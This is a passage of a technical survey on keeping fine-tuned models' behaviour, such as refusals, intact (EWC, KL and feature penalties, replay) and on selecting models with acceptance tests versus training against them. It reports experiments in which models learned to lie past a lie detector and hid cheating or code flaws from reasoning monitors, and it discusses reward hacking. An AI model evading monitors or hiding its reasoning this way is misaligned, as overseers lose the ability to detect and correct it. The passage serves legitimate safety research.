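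The table compares this result with three alternatives. The old-task loss is EWC's own estimate, $\tfrac12(9\theta_1^2+0.1\theta_2^2)$.

| Method | Final weights | Estimated old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 1) | 4.55 | 0 |
| EWC | (0.1, 0.909) | 0.086 | 0.41 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | (0.138, 0.138) | 0.086 | 0.74 |
| First weight frozen, second free | (0, 1) | 0.050 | 0.50 |

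The equal penalty has a strength of 6.26, chosen to protect the old task as well as EWC does. It does much worse on the new task because it also restricts the second weight, which could have moved almost freely. Freezing the first weight, as a hard constraint would, protects the old task slightly better than EWC but gives up some of the gain on the new task. With $\lambda=1$, EWC has the lowest sum of the two losses by construction, though a developer may want a different balance between them.

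If the true Fisher matrix has an off-diagonal entry of 0.9, moving both weights in the same direction adds $0.9\times0.1\times0.909\approx0.082$ to the old-task loss. The true total is then about 0.168, about twice EWC's estimate. A penalty that used the whole matrix would have moved the weights to about $(0.02, 0.89)$, with an old-task loss of 0.057. If the entry were $-0.9$ instead, the true loss at EWC's solution would be below 0.005, and the penalty would have restricted the weights more than necessary.

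### A fixed price and a fixed limit

A penalty weight does not cap the loss on the old task. If the new task's loss in the example were ten times as steep, the same $\lambda$ would move the weights to about $(0.53, 0.99)$, and the estimated old-task loss would rise from 0.086 to 1.30. A true constraint that capped this loss at 0.086 would give the same weights as before, because multiplying the new task's loss by ten does not change which of the permitted settings minimizes it. In a simple problem like this one, every cap has a matching value of $\lambda$, but the developer does not know it in advance, and it changes from task to task.

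Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, used a true constraint in early work on fact editing. They wanted to cap the rise in average loss on all the facts they were not editing, but enforcing that cap during training was too expensive. They capped the movement of the weights instead:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\delta$$

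Their results were most stable when they measured distance as the largest change in any single weight. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm moves any weight that has gone too far back to the edge of its permitted range.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base, an early language model that answered 50.5% of their factual questions correctly before editing. They changed 32 facts by training only its last layer. Without the cap, the model answered 82.5% of questions about the edited facts correctly, but only 1.1% of the others. With the cap, it answered 77.8% and 43.4% correctly, so it kept most of its accuracy on the unedited facts while losing about five points on the edited ones.

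The cap worked less well for larger updates. With 512 edits to the same layer, accuracy on the other facts fell to 14.7%, and mixing unedited facts into the training data raised it only to 15.3%. The cap strictly limits how far the weights move, but that is only a proxy for how much the model's knowledge changes. It also allows every weight the same range, much like the equal penalty in the example. Zhu and colleagues suggest a version that uses Fisher information instead, which needs more computation.

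### How well Fisher values measure importance

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved performance on the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. EWC let the network learn a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and also found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

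On sets of ten Atari games, an agent without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, although it scored below ten separate networks trained on one game each.

To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values do carry information about importance. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect according to the Fisher matrix did as much harm as the noise that spared important weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights don't matter. A hard constraint that uses the same estimate to decide which directions are free would have the same weakness, and it would have no penalty to limit movement in those directions.

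Many implementations also compute the Fisher values inaccurately. The exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every possible answer to every example, which takes a lot of computation for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces. A common shortcut, called the empirical Fisher, uses only the recorded answer. A cruder one adds up the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. Van de Ven points out that two popular software libraries do this.

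Van de Ven measured the effect by splitting CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five tasks and running each version of EWC 30 times.

| How the Fisher values were computed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No EWC | 69.5% |
| Batch shortcut | 83.4% |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.3% |
| Exact, from 500 examples | 84.6% |
| Exact, from all examples | 84.9% |

Every version helped a lot, and the exact calculation added about another point and a half. Using fewer examples worked better than approximating the values for each one. The choice of method has a larger effect on the $\lambda$ needed. On a digit benchmark, the batch shortcut needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did, so a developer who copies $\lambda$ from another project may get almost no protection, or far too much.

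EWC needs a correction when a model goes through several updates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a separate penalty for each past task, centred on the weights the model had after learning it. Huszár showed that this counts early data twice from the third task onwards, because the weights after the second task already reflect the penalty for the first. He recommends a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, that uses the sum of all past Fisher values. This also keeps storage constant however many updates follow.

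### Deriving the penalty from what it should preserve

Huszár derives EWC as an approximate posterior. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) starts instead from the behaviour that an update should preserve. The developer chooses a measurable quantity, penalises the squared distance from its old value, and approximates that distance for small changes in the weights.

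Suppose the chosen quantity is the loss on each old example. If the weights change by $\Delta$, the loss on example $i$ changes by about $g_i^{\top}\Delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss. Averaging the squared changes over $N$ examples gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i^{\top}\Delta)^2=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_ig_i^{\top}\right)\Delta .$$

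For a model trained to predict the right answer, the matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher, so EWC as commonly implemented penalises changes in the loss on each old example.

The penalty gives little weight to the examples the model handles best, because the gradient shrinks as the model grows more confident in the right answer. With two possible answers, an example's contribution is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right one. Other things being equal, an example with $p=0.99$ counts 1/2,500 as much as one with $p=0.5$. Yet later training can still make the model forget it. If a model refuses harmful requests with near certainty, the penalty may give those refusals very little protection. Wiest also found that corrupted examples with a high loss dominate the penalty.

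The exact Fisher reduces the problem but does not remove it. Its contribution in the same case is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the ratio is about 25.

Wiest's improved version, IEWC, divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the model's output. The penalty then depends on how far the output moves in the direction that would change its loss, rather than on how confident the model was. On ImageNet-R, a set of images in unusual styles, IEWC was 2.00 points more accurate than EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Variants of IEWC matched or beat EWC on other kinds of task, including language. The improvement is modest, and IEWC, like EWC, relies on an approximation that holds only near the old weights.

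### Penalties on outputs and internal features

A developer can also measure the change in behaviour directly while training runs. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and the original:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

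A penalty can discourage fine-tuning from changing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Computing this penalty requires the original model's predictions at every training step. With LoRA, the training code can get them by switching off the added weights and running the same text again, without keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

A large shift in the model's answers incurs the same KL penalty whether the model has become dangerous or has learned what the developer wanted to teach it. Kaczér and colleagues found that the penalty hindered learning on an artificial arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's.

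Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, protect the model's internal signals, or features. Their method, LDIFS, minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Phi_\theta(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $\Phi_\theta(x_i)$ joins the features from several layers into one long vector. They argue that distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, because two very different sets of weights can produce nearly the same outputs. Matching only the last layer's features did not prevent much forgetting.

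Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images to text, on photographs of house numbers. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier using its features could label eight other image datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy fell by 11.1 points. A penalty on the distance between weights reduced the loss to 2.8 points, and LDIFS reduced it to 0.7. Both methods lowered accuracy on house numbers only slightly, from 97.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 96.5% with the weight penalty and 97.0% with LDIFS.

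Both penalties are usually computed on the new task's data. During maths training, a KL penalty would compare answers to maths problems but not to harmful requests, so it could protect refusals only indirectly, by preserving parts of the network that both behaviours use. Mukhoti and colleagues found such indirect protection when they applied LDIFS to satellite images: the features for everyday objects and traffic signs also stayed close to the original. Their evidence comes from image models, however, and a developer who cares about refusals has good reason to include harmful requests in the penalty's data.

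### Training with stored examples

Replay does this by keeping a sample of old data and using it during the update. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) adapted several such methods to language models, using harmful requests and refusals as the stored examples.

Average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses the examples to correct the direction of each training step. It computes the gradient $g$ of the new task's loss and the gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ of the average loss on the stored examples. If $g^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}$ is negative, a step that helps the new task would harm the old behaviour, and the algorithm replaces $g$ with

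$$g-\frac{g^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}} .$$

This removes the conflicting part, so a very small step leaves the average loss on the stored examples unchanged. A-GEM is really a hard constraint, but a much looser one than AlphaEdit's, because it blocks only one direction at a time, and only when there is a conflict.

A-GEM prevents the stored loss from increasing only to a first approximation, although Alssum and colleagues describe it as ensuring that the loss does not increase. In the two-weight example, the old task's gradient is zero at the starting point, so A-GEM does not correct the first step, which moves both weights to 0.1 with a step size of 0.1. There the old task's gradient is $(0.9, 0.01)$, and the correction stops almost all further movement of the first weight in the harmful direction. The increase in the old task's loss from the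 first step remains, and each later step can add a little more.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores the original model's outputs along with the examples. For each stored input $x$ it keeps $z$, the raw scores that the original model gave to every possible next word. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal B}\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the stored set and $f_\theta(x)$ gives the current model's scores. DER protects the full pattern of scores on each stored input, so a gain on one example cannot cancel a loss on another, as it can in A-GEM's average. It also measures the real outputs at each step, unlike EWC, whose estimate gets worse as the weights move away from where they started. DER gave the best balance of safety and usefulness in Alssum and colleagues' comparison. Its direct protection extends only to stored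 inputs, though, and it will preserve the original model's mistakes on them as faithfully as its good answers.

### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Kaczér and colleagues also tested two penalty-free methods meant to prevent emergent misalignment. This is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws.

Preventive steering adds a vector for an unwanted trait to the model's internal signals during training. To find the vector, the developer has the model answer the same questions under an "evil" instruction and a helpful one, and takes the average difference in its internal signals. The vector already makes the model behave badly, so training changes the weights less in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training.

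Inoculation prompting does something similar through the prompt. During training, the developer replaces the model's usual instructions with "You are an evil, malicious assistant" and restores them afterwards. The bad examples fit this temporary instruction, so there is less pressure to change the model's general character.

Unlike a KL penalty, these methods target one trait and don't restrict other changes, so the developer has to know in advance which trait to suppress. They can also obstruct learning. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding an evil trait in reinforcement learning could prevent the model from learning the task at all.

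### What protection costs in a language model

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, measured the trade-off between old and new behaviour by varying the strength of EWC. They trained GPT-2 Large with LoRA on eight kinds of text in turn, including medical abstracts, financial text and fiction. They scored the model by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the table, the gain is the average fall in perplexity on each kind of text immediately after training on it. Forgetting is the change in perplexity on the first seven kinds from before any of this training to the end of it.

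| Method | Gain on new text | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 24.3% | +11.7% |
| EWC, $\lambda=10^3$ | 24.1% | +3.3% |
| EWC, $\lambda=10^4$ | 21.5% | −5.3% |
| EWC, $\lambda=10^5$ | 14.7% | −11.7% |
| Replay | 22.4% | −13.7% |

Without a penalty, the model ended up worse at the earlier kinds of text than if it had never trained on them. A negative figure means the model kept some of what it had learned. With the strongest penalty, it kept most of its gains, but those gains were much smaller to begin with.

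Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to $10^3$ reduced forgetting by 8.4 points and gain by only 0.2 points. Raising it from $10^4$ to $10^5$ reduced forgetting by another 6.4 points but reduced gain by 6.8 points. A penalty should encourage training to give up first the changes that do the most harm for the least benefit, and these results are consistent with that.

The experiment may understate what EWC can do. LoRA builds its change to a weight matrix by multiplying two smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, and Yao and colleagues applied the penalty to the entries of each one separately. The model's behaviour depends only on the product $AB$, so doubling $A$ and halving $B$ changes nothing, but separate penalties still discourage it. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared separate penalties with a penalty on the product on CIFAR-100,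 an image benchmark. Final accuracy was 83.0% without EWC, 86.4% with separate penalties and 87.9% with a penalty on the product. Penalising the product needed 6 GB of extra memory, against 4 GB for separate penalties.

In Yao and colleagues' experiment, replay did better than the strongest EWC setting on both measures. The replay runs kept only 16 sequences from each earlier kind of text, about a megabyte in total, and used them in every fourth training step. EWC is still useful when a developer cannot keep old data for privacy or licensing reasons, because it needs only the stored Fisher values and the old weights. Losing the old data is less of an obstacle to preserving refusals, since a developer can write new harmful requests and record how the original model answers them.

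## The argument for keeping the test out of training

Penalties and replay make a measure of old behaviour part of what training optimises. The main argument for acceptance tests is that a measure is no longer useful as a test once a model has been trained on it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If training rewards a model for refusing the requests on a safety test, a high score may only mean that the model has learned to refuse those particular requests.

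An acceptance test might seem to have the same problem, because developers who discard models until one passes are also pursuing a high score. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that selecting models with a test is different in kind from training them to pass it. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* weighs this argument against others. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.)

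### Rejecting bad models and teaching them to pass

In MacDermott's example, a model is good if it behaves as its developers intend and bad otherwise. A developer has a long list of training methods, and 10% of them produce a good model. A test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 training runs.

| Use of the test | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Share of passing models that are good |
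|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Selection, with a second independent test | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Training against the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The last row assumes that training teaches every model to pass and changes nothing else. MacDermott expects this because the test is easy to get around. Close to any bad model that fails is another bad model, with slightly different weights, that passes. A penalty for failing would push training over that short distance, whereas turning a bad model into a good one would take a much larger change. The 50% follows from arithmetic, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a prediction about how training behaves.

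MacDermott compares this to someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If they stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed will probably speak French. But if they put the sentence and the prize on a poster, most people who come forward will have looked up the translation.

Selection takes many training runs. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 runs for each one accepted, or about 11 with the second test. That many attempts may be practical for a fact edit that takes seconds, but perhaps not for a large training run. Selection also doesn't produce more good models. With one test, the developer needs about 11 runs for each good model deployed, compared with 10 when training against the test. But fewer bad models reach users, one for each good model instead of nine. When the candidate is an update, the developer can also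 keep the existing model after a rejection.

The 90% in the second row depends on the two tests making independent errors. If the same bad models pass both, the second test adds nothing.

### Rare good models, shared causes and guided search

Bayes' rule gives the general result in terms of odds, the ratio of good models to bad ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

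The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the test separates good models from bad ones. The second is the odds before testing, which depend on the share of candidates that are good (the base rate). In MacDermott's example, a likelihood ratio of 9 turns odds of 1:9 into even odds.

A weak test helps little when good models are rare. If 1% of candidates are good and they are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. A model would have to pass seven independent tests of that quality before it was more likely to be good than bad. MacDermott accepts this limit, and was arguing against the view that developers who detect misbehaviour can only stop or train against the detector. Keeping the test out of training is a third option, and its value depends on how common good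 models are and how well the test distinguishes them from bad ones.

A more damaging objection is that candidates may fail for a shared reason. A base rate of 10% could mean that each training method has its own 10% chance of working, or that there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. In the second case, a developer who keeps trying until a model passes ends up with a good one only 10% of the time, because if no method works, a bad model will eventually pass by luck. Each failure before a pass makes the passing model much less likely to be good. The probability is 50% if the first model passes, 10% after one failure, and about 1% after two.

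In practice, candidate models often fail for the same reasons. All three versions of OLMo that Cao and colleagues trained on maths had weakened refusals, although their random seeds differed, so retrying with a new seed would probably have produced another failure. Changing the data or the training method gives more varied candidates to select from.

The Bayes calculation also assumes that test results do not influence which candidates come next. In practice, developers look at what failed and adjust the next run. Suppose these adjustments raise the pass rate of bad models from 10% to 30% without producing more good ones. The probability that a passing model is good then falls from 50% to 25%.

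MacDermott concedes that developers search this way but regards it as much closer to random sampling than training is. There is good reason to agree, since a pass or a fail gives the developer one bit of information per run, while gradient training uses its objective to adjust every weight at every step. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a related idea proposed in 2021 by Arora and Zhang, who estimate overfitting by how much information it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test. A short description can contain few details of the test.

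More detailed results weaken this protection. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), a common explanation for why benchmarks stay reliable despite heavy reuse is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on a single best score. With many criteria, there are many ways to be best. The number of test questions needed for reliable results can then grow with the square root of the number of submissions, even if developers learn only which model is approximately best. A safety test that reports separate scores for fraud, weapons and self-harm therefore reveals more than one that reports only pass or fail.

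### A pass mark and a top score

MacDermott's developer accepts the first model that passes. Many developers instead train several models and keep the one with the highest score, which selects more strongly for high test scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example that helps show the difference. The example concerns three possible outputs of one model, but the same numbers can describe three kinds of candidate model.

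| Kind of candidate | Share of all candidates | Chance of being acceptable | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 90% | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 60% | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 40% | 0.64 |

The score is partly based on an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. A randomly chosen candidate is acceptable 74% of the time. If the developer takes the first candidate that scores above 0.6, the figure rises to 88%. If they take the highest scorer out of four, it is 84%, but it falls to 81% with ten candidates and 47% with a hundred, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a C. If they raise the pass mark to 0.63, only C passes and the figure drops to 40%. A moderate pass mark works well here because it doesn't favour C over A.

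Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. They study best-of-n sampling, where a model writes $n$ answers and a scoring model picks one. They prove that as $n$ grows, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. In the table's example, true quality peaks at four answers. To find the peak, a developer needs some measurements of true quality as well as the scoring model's scores.

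Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n gets worse once $n$ passes a critical value. They also propose a method that accepts answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the score but limit how strongly the method can favour answers the model rarely gives. They prove that its performance does not fall as $n$ grows. On the GSM8K maths problems, accuracy with best-of-n rose and then fell, while their method kept its gains.

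Developers also select whole models by top score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, before it launched Llama 4. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one when the weaker family's developer submitted several variants and published only the best.

How far a developer can safely raise a pass mark depends on the test's largest errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error, and consider accepting only candidates with $U \ge t$. They assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are not very rare, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, then

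$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

If extreme errors are common enough, an enormous score is almost always the result of an enormous error, so the strictest selection does no better than a random choice. If they are rare enough and true quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the pass mark. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that maximising a measure does little damage when its errors follow a normal distribution but can become harmful when they follow a power law.

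Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models (models trained to score answers). They also note that error and true quality are probably not independent in practice. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason to avoid very strict selection. It doesn't undermine a test with a moderate pass mark, but it shows that selection is not always immune to Goodhart's law.

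### When training on the test wins

A 2025 reply to MacDermott starts from the same odds formula but points out that every term in it depends on how the developer trains. Training on a proxy may weaken the test but still produce more good models. It is the better choice when it raises the odds before testing by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio.

In the example, selection alone has a likelihood ratio of 9 and prior odds of 1:9, so the final probability is 50%. If training on the test makes the test useless, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and training does better only if it raises the base rate above 50%. If the ratio falls only to 3, a base rate above 25% is enough.

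The reply suggests that timing could make such a rise possible. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour, so rewarding the behaviour at that stage could shape what the model becomes. A more capable model might pass the same test without any change in its aims. The test would then be worthless at the end of training, but its early use would already have shaped the model.

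The reply also questions whether MacDermott's point about nearby weights settles the matter. If the rest of the training objective strongly favours bad models that fail the test over bad models that pass it, a small reward for passing would have little effect. If it favours neither, the same reward could easily teach bad models to pass. We can't tell which case applies from how close the two kinds of model are in weight space.

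A limited budget can also favour training on the test. Suppose doing so raises the base rate of good models to 30% but makes the test useless. A model that passes under selection is still more likely to be good, but a developer who can afford only three runs has a 45% chance of seeing any model pass, and so a 22% chance of deploying a good one. Training on the test gives a 30% chance of deploying a good model after a single run, but also a 70% chance of deploying a bad one, compared with 22% under selection. A developer who already has a safe model to fall back on should usually prefer selection here, but one who has to deploy something might not.

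MacDermott's case therefore holds only if candidates vary independently, test results do not guide the search too closely, and training can more easily make a model fool the test than improve it. The reply holds only if training on the proxy improves models substantially before they learn to fool it. Its author also recommends using a good test on trial runs to identify bad training methods, rather than repeatedly drawing from the same list. This makes better use of each failure, but it brings back the problem of test results guiding the search.

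### Experiments that select and train on the same proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early direct comparison. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers against these proxies, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

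$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha'-\beta'\log d).$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and further selection lowers the gold score while the proxy score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, however, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

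This counts against the idea that selection is always the safer way to use a proxy. But Gao and colleagues chose the top-scoring answer from up to 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10. Choosing the best of six gives about 1. Developers who test a handful of candidate models therefore apply far less selection pressure than Gao and colleagues did, and if they use a pass mark, they don't select for the highest score.

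Random noise in the proxy cannot fully explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the proxy score, though by less than the score does. With equal variances, for example, each extra point on the proxy raises expected quality by half a point. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the errors had some other structure.

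*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain from optimising against a proxy grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the proxy contains too little information to justify more optimisation. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on $M$, both for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

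Aouad and colleagues imitated the ideal result of reinforcement learning without running it. They gave more weight to high-scoring answers from the original model. Like best-of-n, this method can only choose among answers the original model already gives, so the experiment doesn't test MacDermott's concern that training will produce new ways to pass.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Gemma-3-12B, against internal detectors. They built probes that estimate whether the model has properly corrected or withdrawn a false claim, then used reinforcement learning to reward corrections that the probes scored highly. During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its reward simply by changing its own internal signals. After training, they used the same probes to choose the best of 32 proposed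 corrections.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes, 35 from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Results were only slightly worse without best-of-32. The probes selected corrections about equally well whether they read the original model or the trained one, so training had not visibly degraded them, though Prasad and colleagues caution that more training might. The grader that measured the final results also supplied the labels for the probes, so the results would not reveal errors shared by the grader and the probes.

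Other experiments did produce evasion. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label training data and rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. When the detector was weak and reinforcement learning let the model try many answers, the model learned to lie without setting off the detector. With an accurate detector or a strong KL penalty, it became honest instead. Training only on prewritten answers produced mostly honest models, probably because they had less opportunity to discover which lies went undetected.

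OpenAI researchers also saw a coding model evade a monitor that read its written reasoning and penalised plans to cheat. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts that the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. The same essay describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model being trained to hide flaws in code learned to get past monitoring of either its code or its reasoning alone. When both were monitored at once, the model could not use its reasoning to hide the flaws better without alerting a monitor.

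These results contradict the strongest version of MacDermott's prediction, in which training against a detector never improves the model. Training can still produce evasion, depending on how accurate the detector is and how easily training can find a way around it. A developer can hardly know in advance whether the model will become honest or evasive, and cannot use the training detector to find out afterward, because an honest model and a successfully evasive one both pass. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend additional monitoring with detectors kept out of training.

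### Constraints that use no detector

The argument against training on a test does not apply to every built-in constraint. A cap on how far the weights may move uses no information about harmful requests or any other test item, so it does not directly reward passing the test. If the cap raises the base rate of good models from 10% to 20% and the test's likelihood ratio stays at 9, a model that passes is good with probability 69% instead of 50%. The developer also needs an average of 3.8 runs per accepted model instead of 5.6.

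The likelihood ratio might change, though. A constraint could prevent the obvious failures and leave the subtle ones that the test also misses. The base rate would still rise, but each pass would be weaker evidence than before.

Constraints that use reference data come closer to training on the test. AlphaEdit's projector and the EWC penalty use data to decide which weight changes to limit. If those data are Wikipedia facts or old training examples, a separate safety test stays mostly independent. A KL penalty on harmful requests preserves the answers that a refusal test scores. Replay with refusals goes further by training on examples of the behaviour under test. If the stored requests closely resemble the test questions, a good score no longer shows much about refusals in general.

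A constraint also does not make it safe to train on a detector. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original by occasionally producing an extremely high-scoring answer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Cundy and Gleave found that a strong penalty can help keep a model honest, but their starting model was already mostly honest, so staying close to it was a good policy.

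A test can also influence an update through the developer's choice of settings. The easiest way to choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one with the best test score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that such tuning is common. BERT's developers chose versions by their scores on a development set, and RoBERTa's developers, working on a later model of the same kind, also reported results on the data they had used to choose. Selecting and reporting on the same data is known to inflate the reported score. A developer who tries twenty values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one with the best refusal score has used the refusal test to build the update, even if the penalty contains no harmful requests.

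## How acceptance tests decide, and how errors build up over many changes

Even a test that had no influence on training can give a wrong result, because developers can run a model on only a limited number of test items. A useless update may beat the current model by luck, and the test may miss the harm done by another update. Over a long series of updates these mistakes accumulate, and so do losses too small to make any single update fail its test.

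### One test, step by step

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to get for neural networks, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a statistical test.

One of their experiments tested updates to a model's weights. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, and then continued training three copies of it with different step sizes. The copy that did best on a set of development images became the candidate. The test had four steps:

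1. Wu and colleagues fixed the candidate, the incumbent, the number of test items and the error level before they saw any test results.
2. They ran both models on the same 25,000 images, which they drew at random from a pool that had played no part in training or in choosing the candidate.
3. They counted the images that only the candidate classified correctly ($W$) and those that only the incumbent did ($L$), and ignored the rest.
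4. They calculated how likely a candidate with no real advantage would be to win at least $W$ of these disagreements, and accepted the candidate if that probability was no higher than the error level.

Running both models on the same images prevents one from getting an easier set than the other. If the candidate is no better, each disagreement is at best a fair coin toss for it, so with $M = W + L$ the probability in step 4 is at most

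$$p = P\big(\text{Binomial}(M, \tfrac12) \ge W\big).$$

A candidate that wins 20 of 30 disagreements has $p = 0.049$, just low enough to pass at an error level of 5%. With 19 wins, $p$ is 0.10.

The first candidate won 3,941 disagreements and lost 954, so Wu and colleagues accepted it and trained three new copies from it. The best of these scored 0.43 points higher on the development images, but in the acceptance test it won 401 disagreements and lost 405, so they kept the incumbent. On a further set of images, the accepted update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected one would have added only 0.04 points.

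At an error level of 5%, a candidate with no real gain has at most a 5% chance of passing. The share of accepted updates that are good also depends, by Bayes' rule, on what fraction of candidates are good to begin with, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

This test looks for an improvement. To check for side effects, a developer needs evidence that an old behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, has not declined by more than a tolerated amount $\varepsilon$. A non-inferiority test does this by starting from the assumption that the candidate is worse by at least $\varepsilon$ and accepting it only if the results contradict that assumption. If developers instead presumed a candidate harmless until a test showed otherwise, they could get almost any update accepted by testing it on very few items.

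### How many test items are enough

Wu and colleagues give a number of items that is always sufficient for one simple test. If the candidate's true gain is $\mu$, the error level is $\alpha$, and the developer wants to detect the gain with probability $1-\beta$ (the test's power), it is enough to have

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

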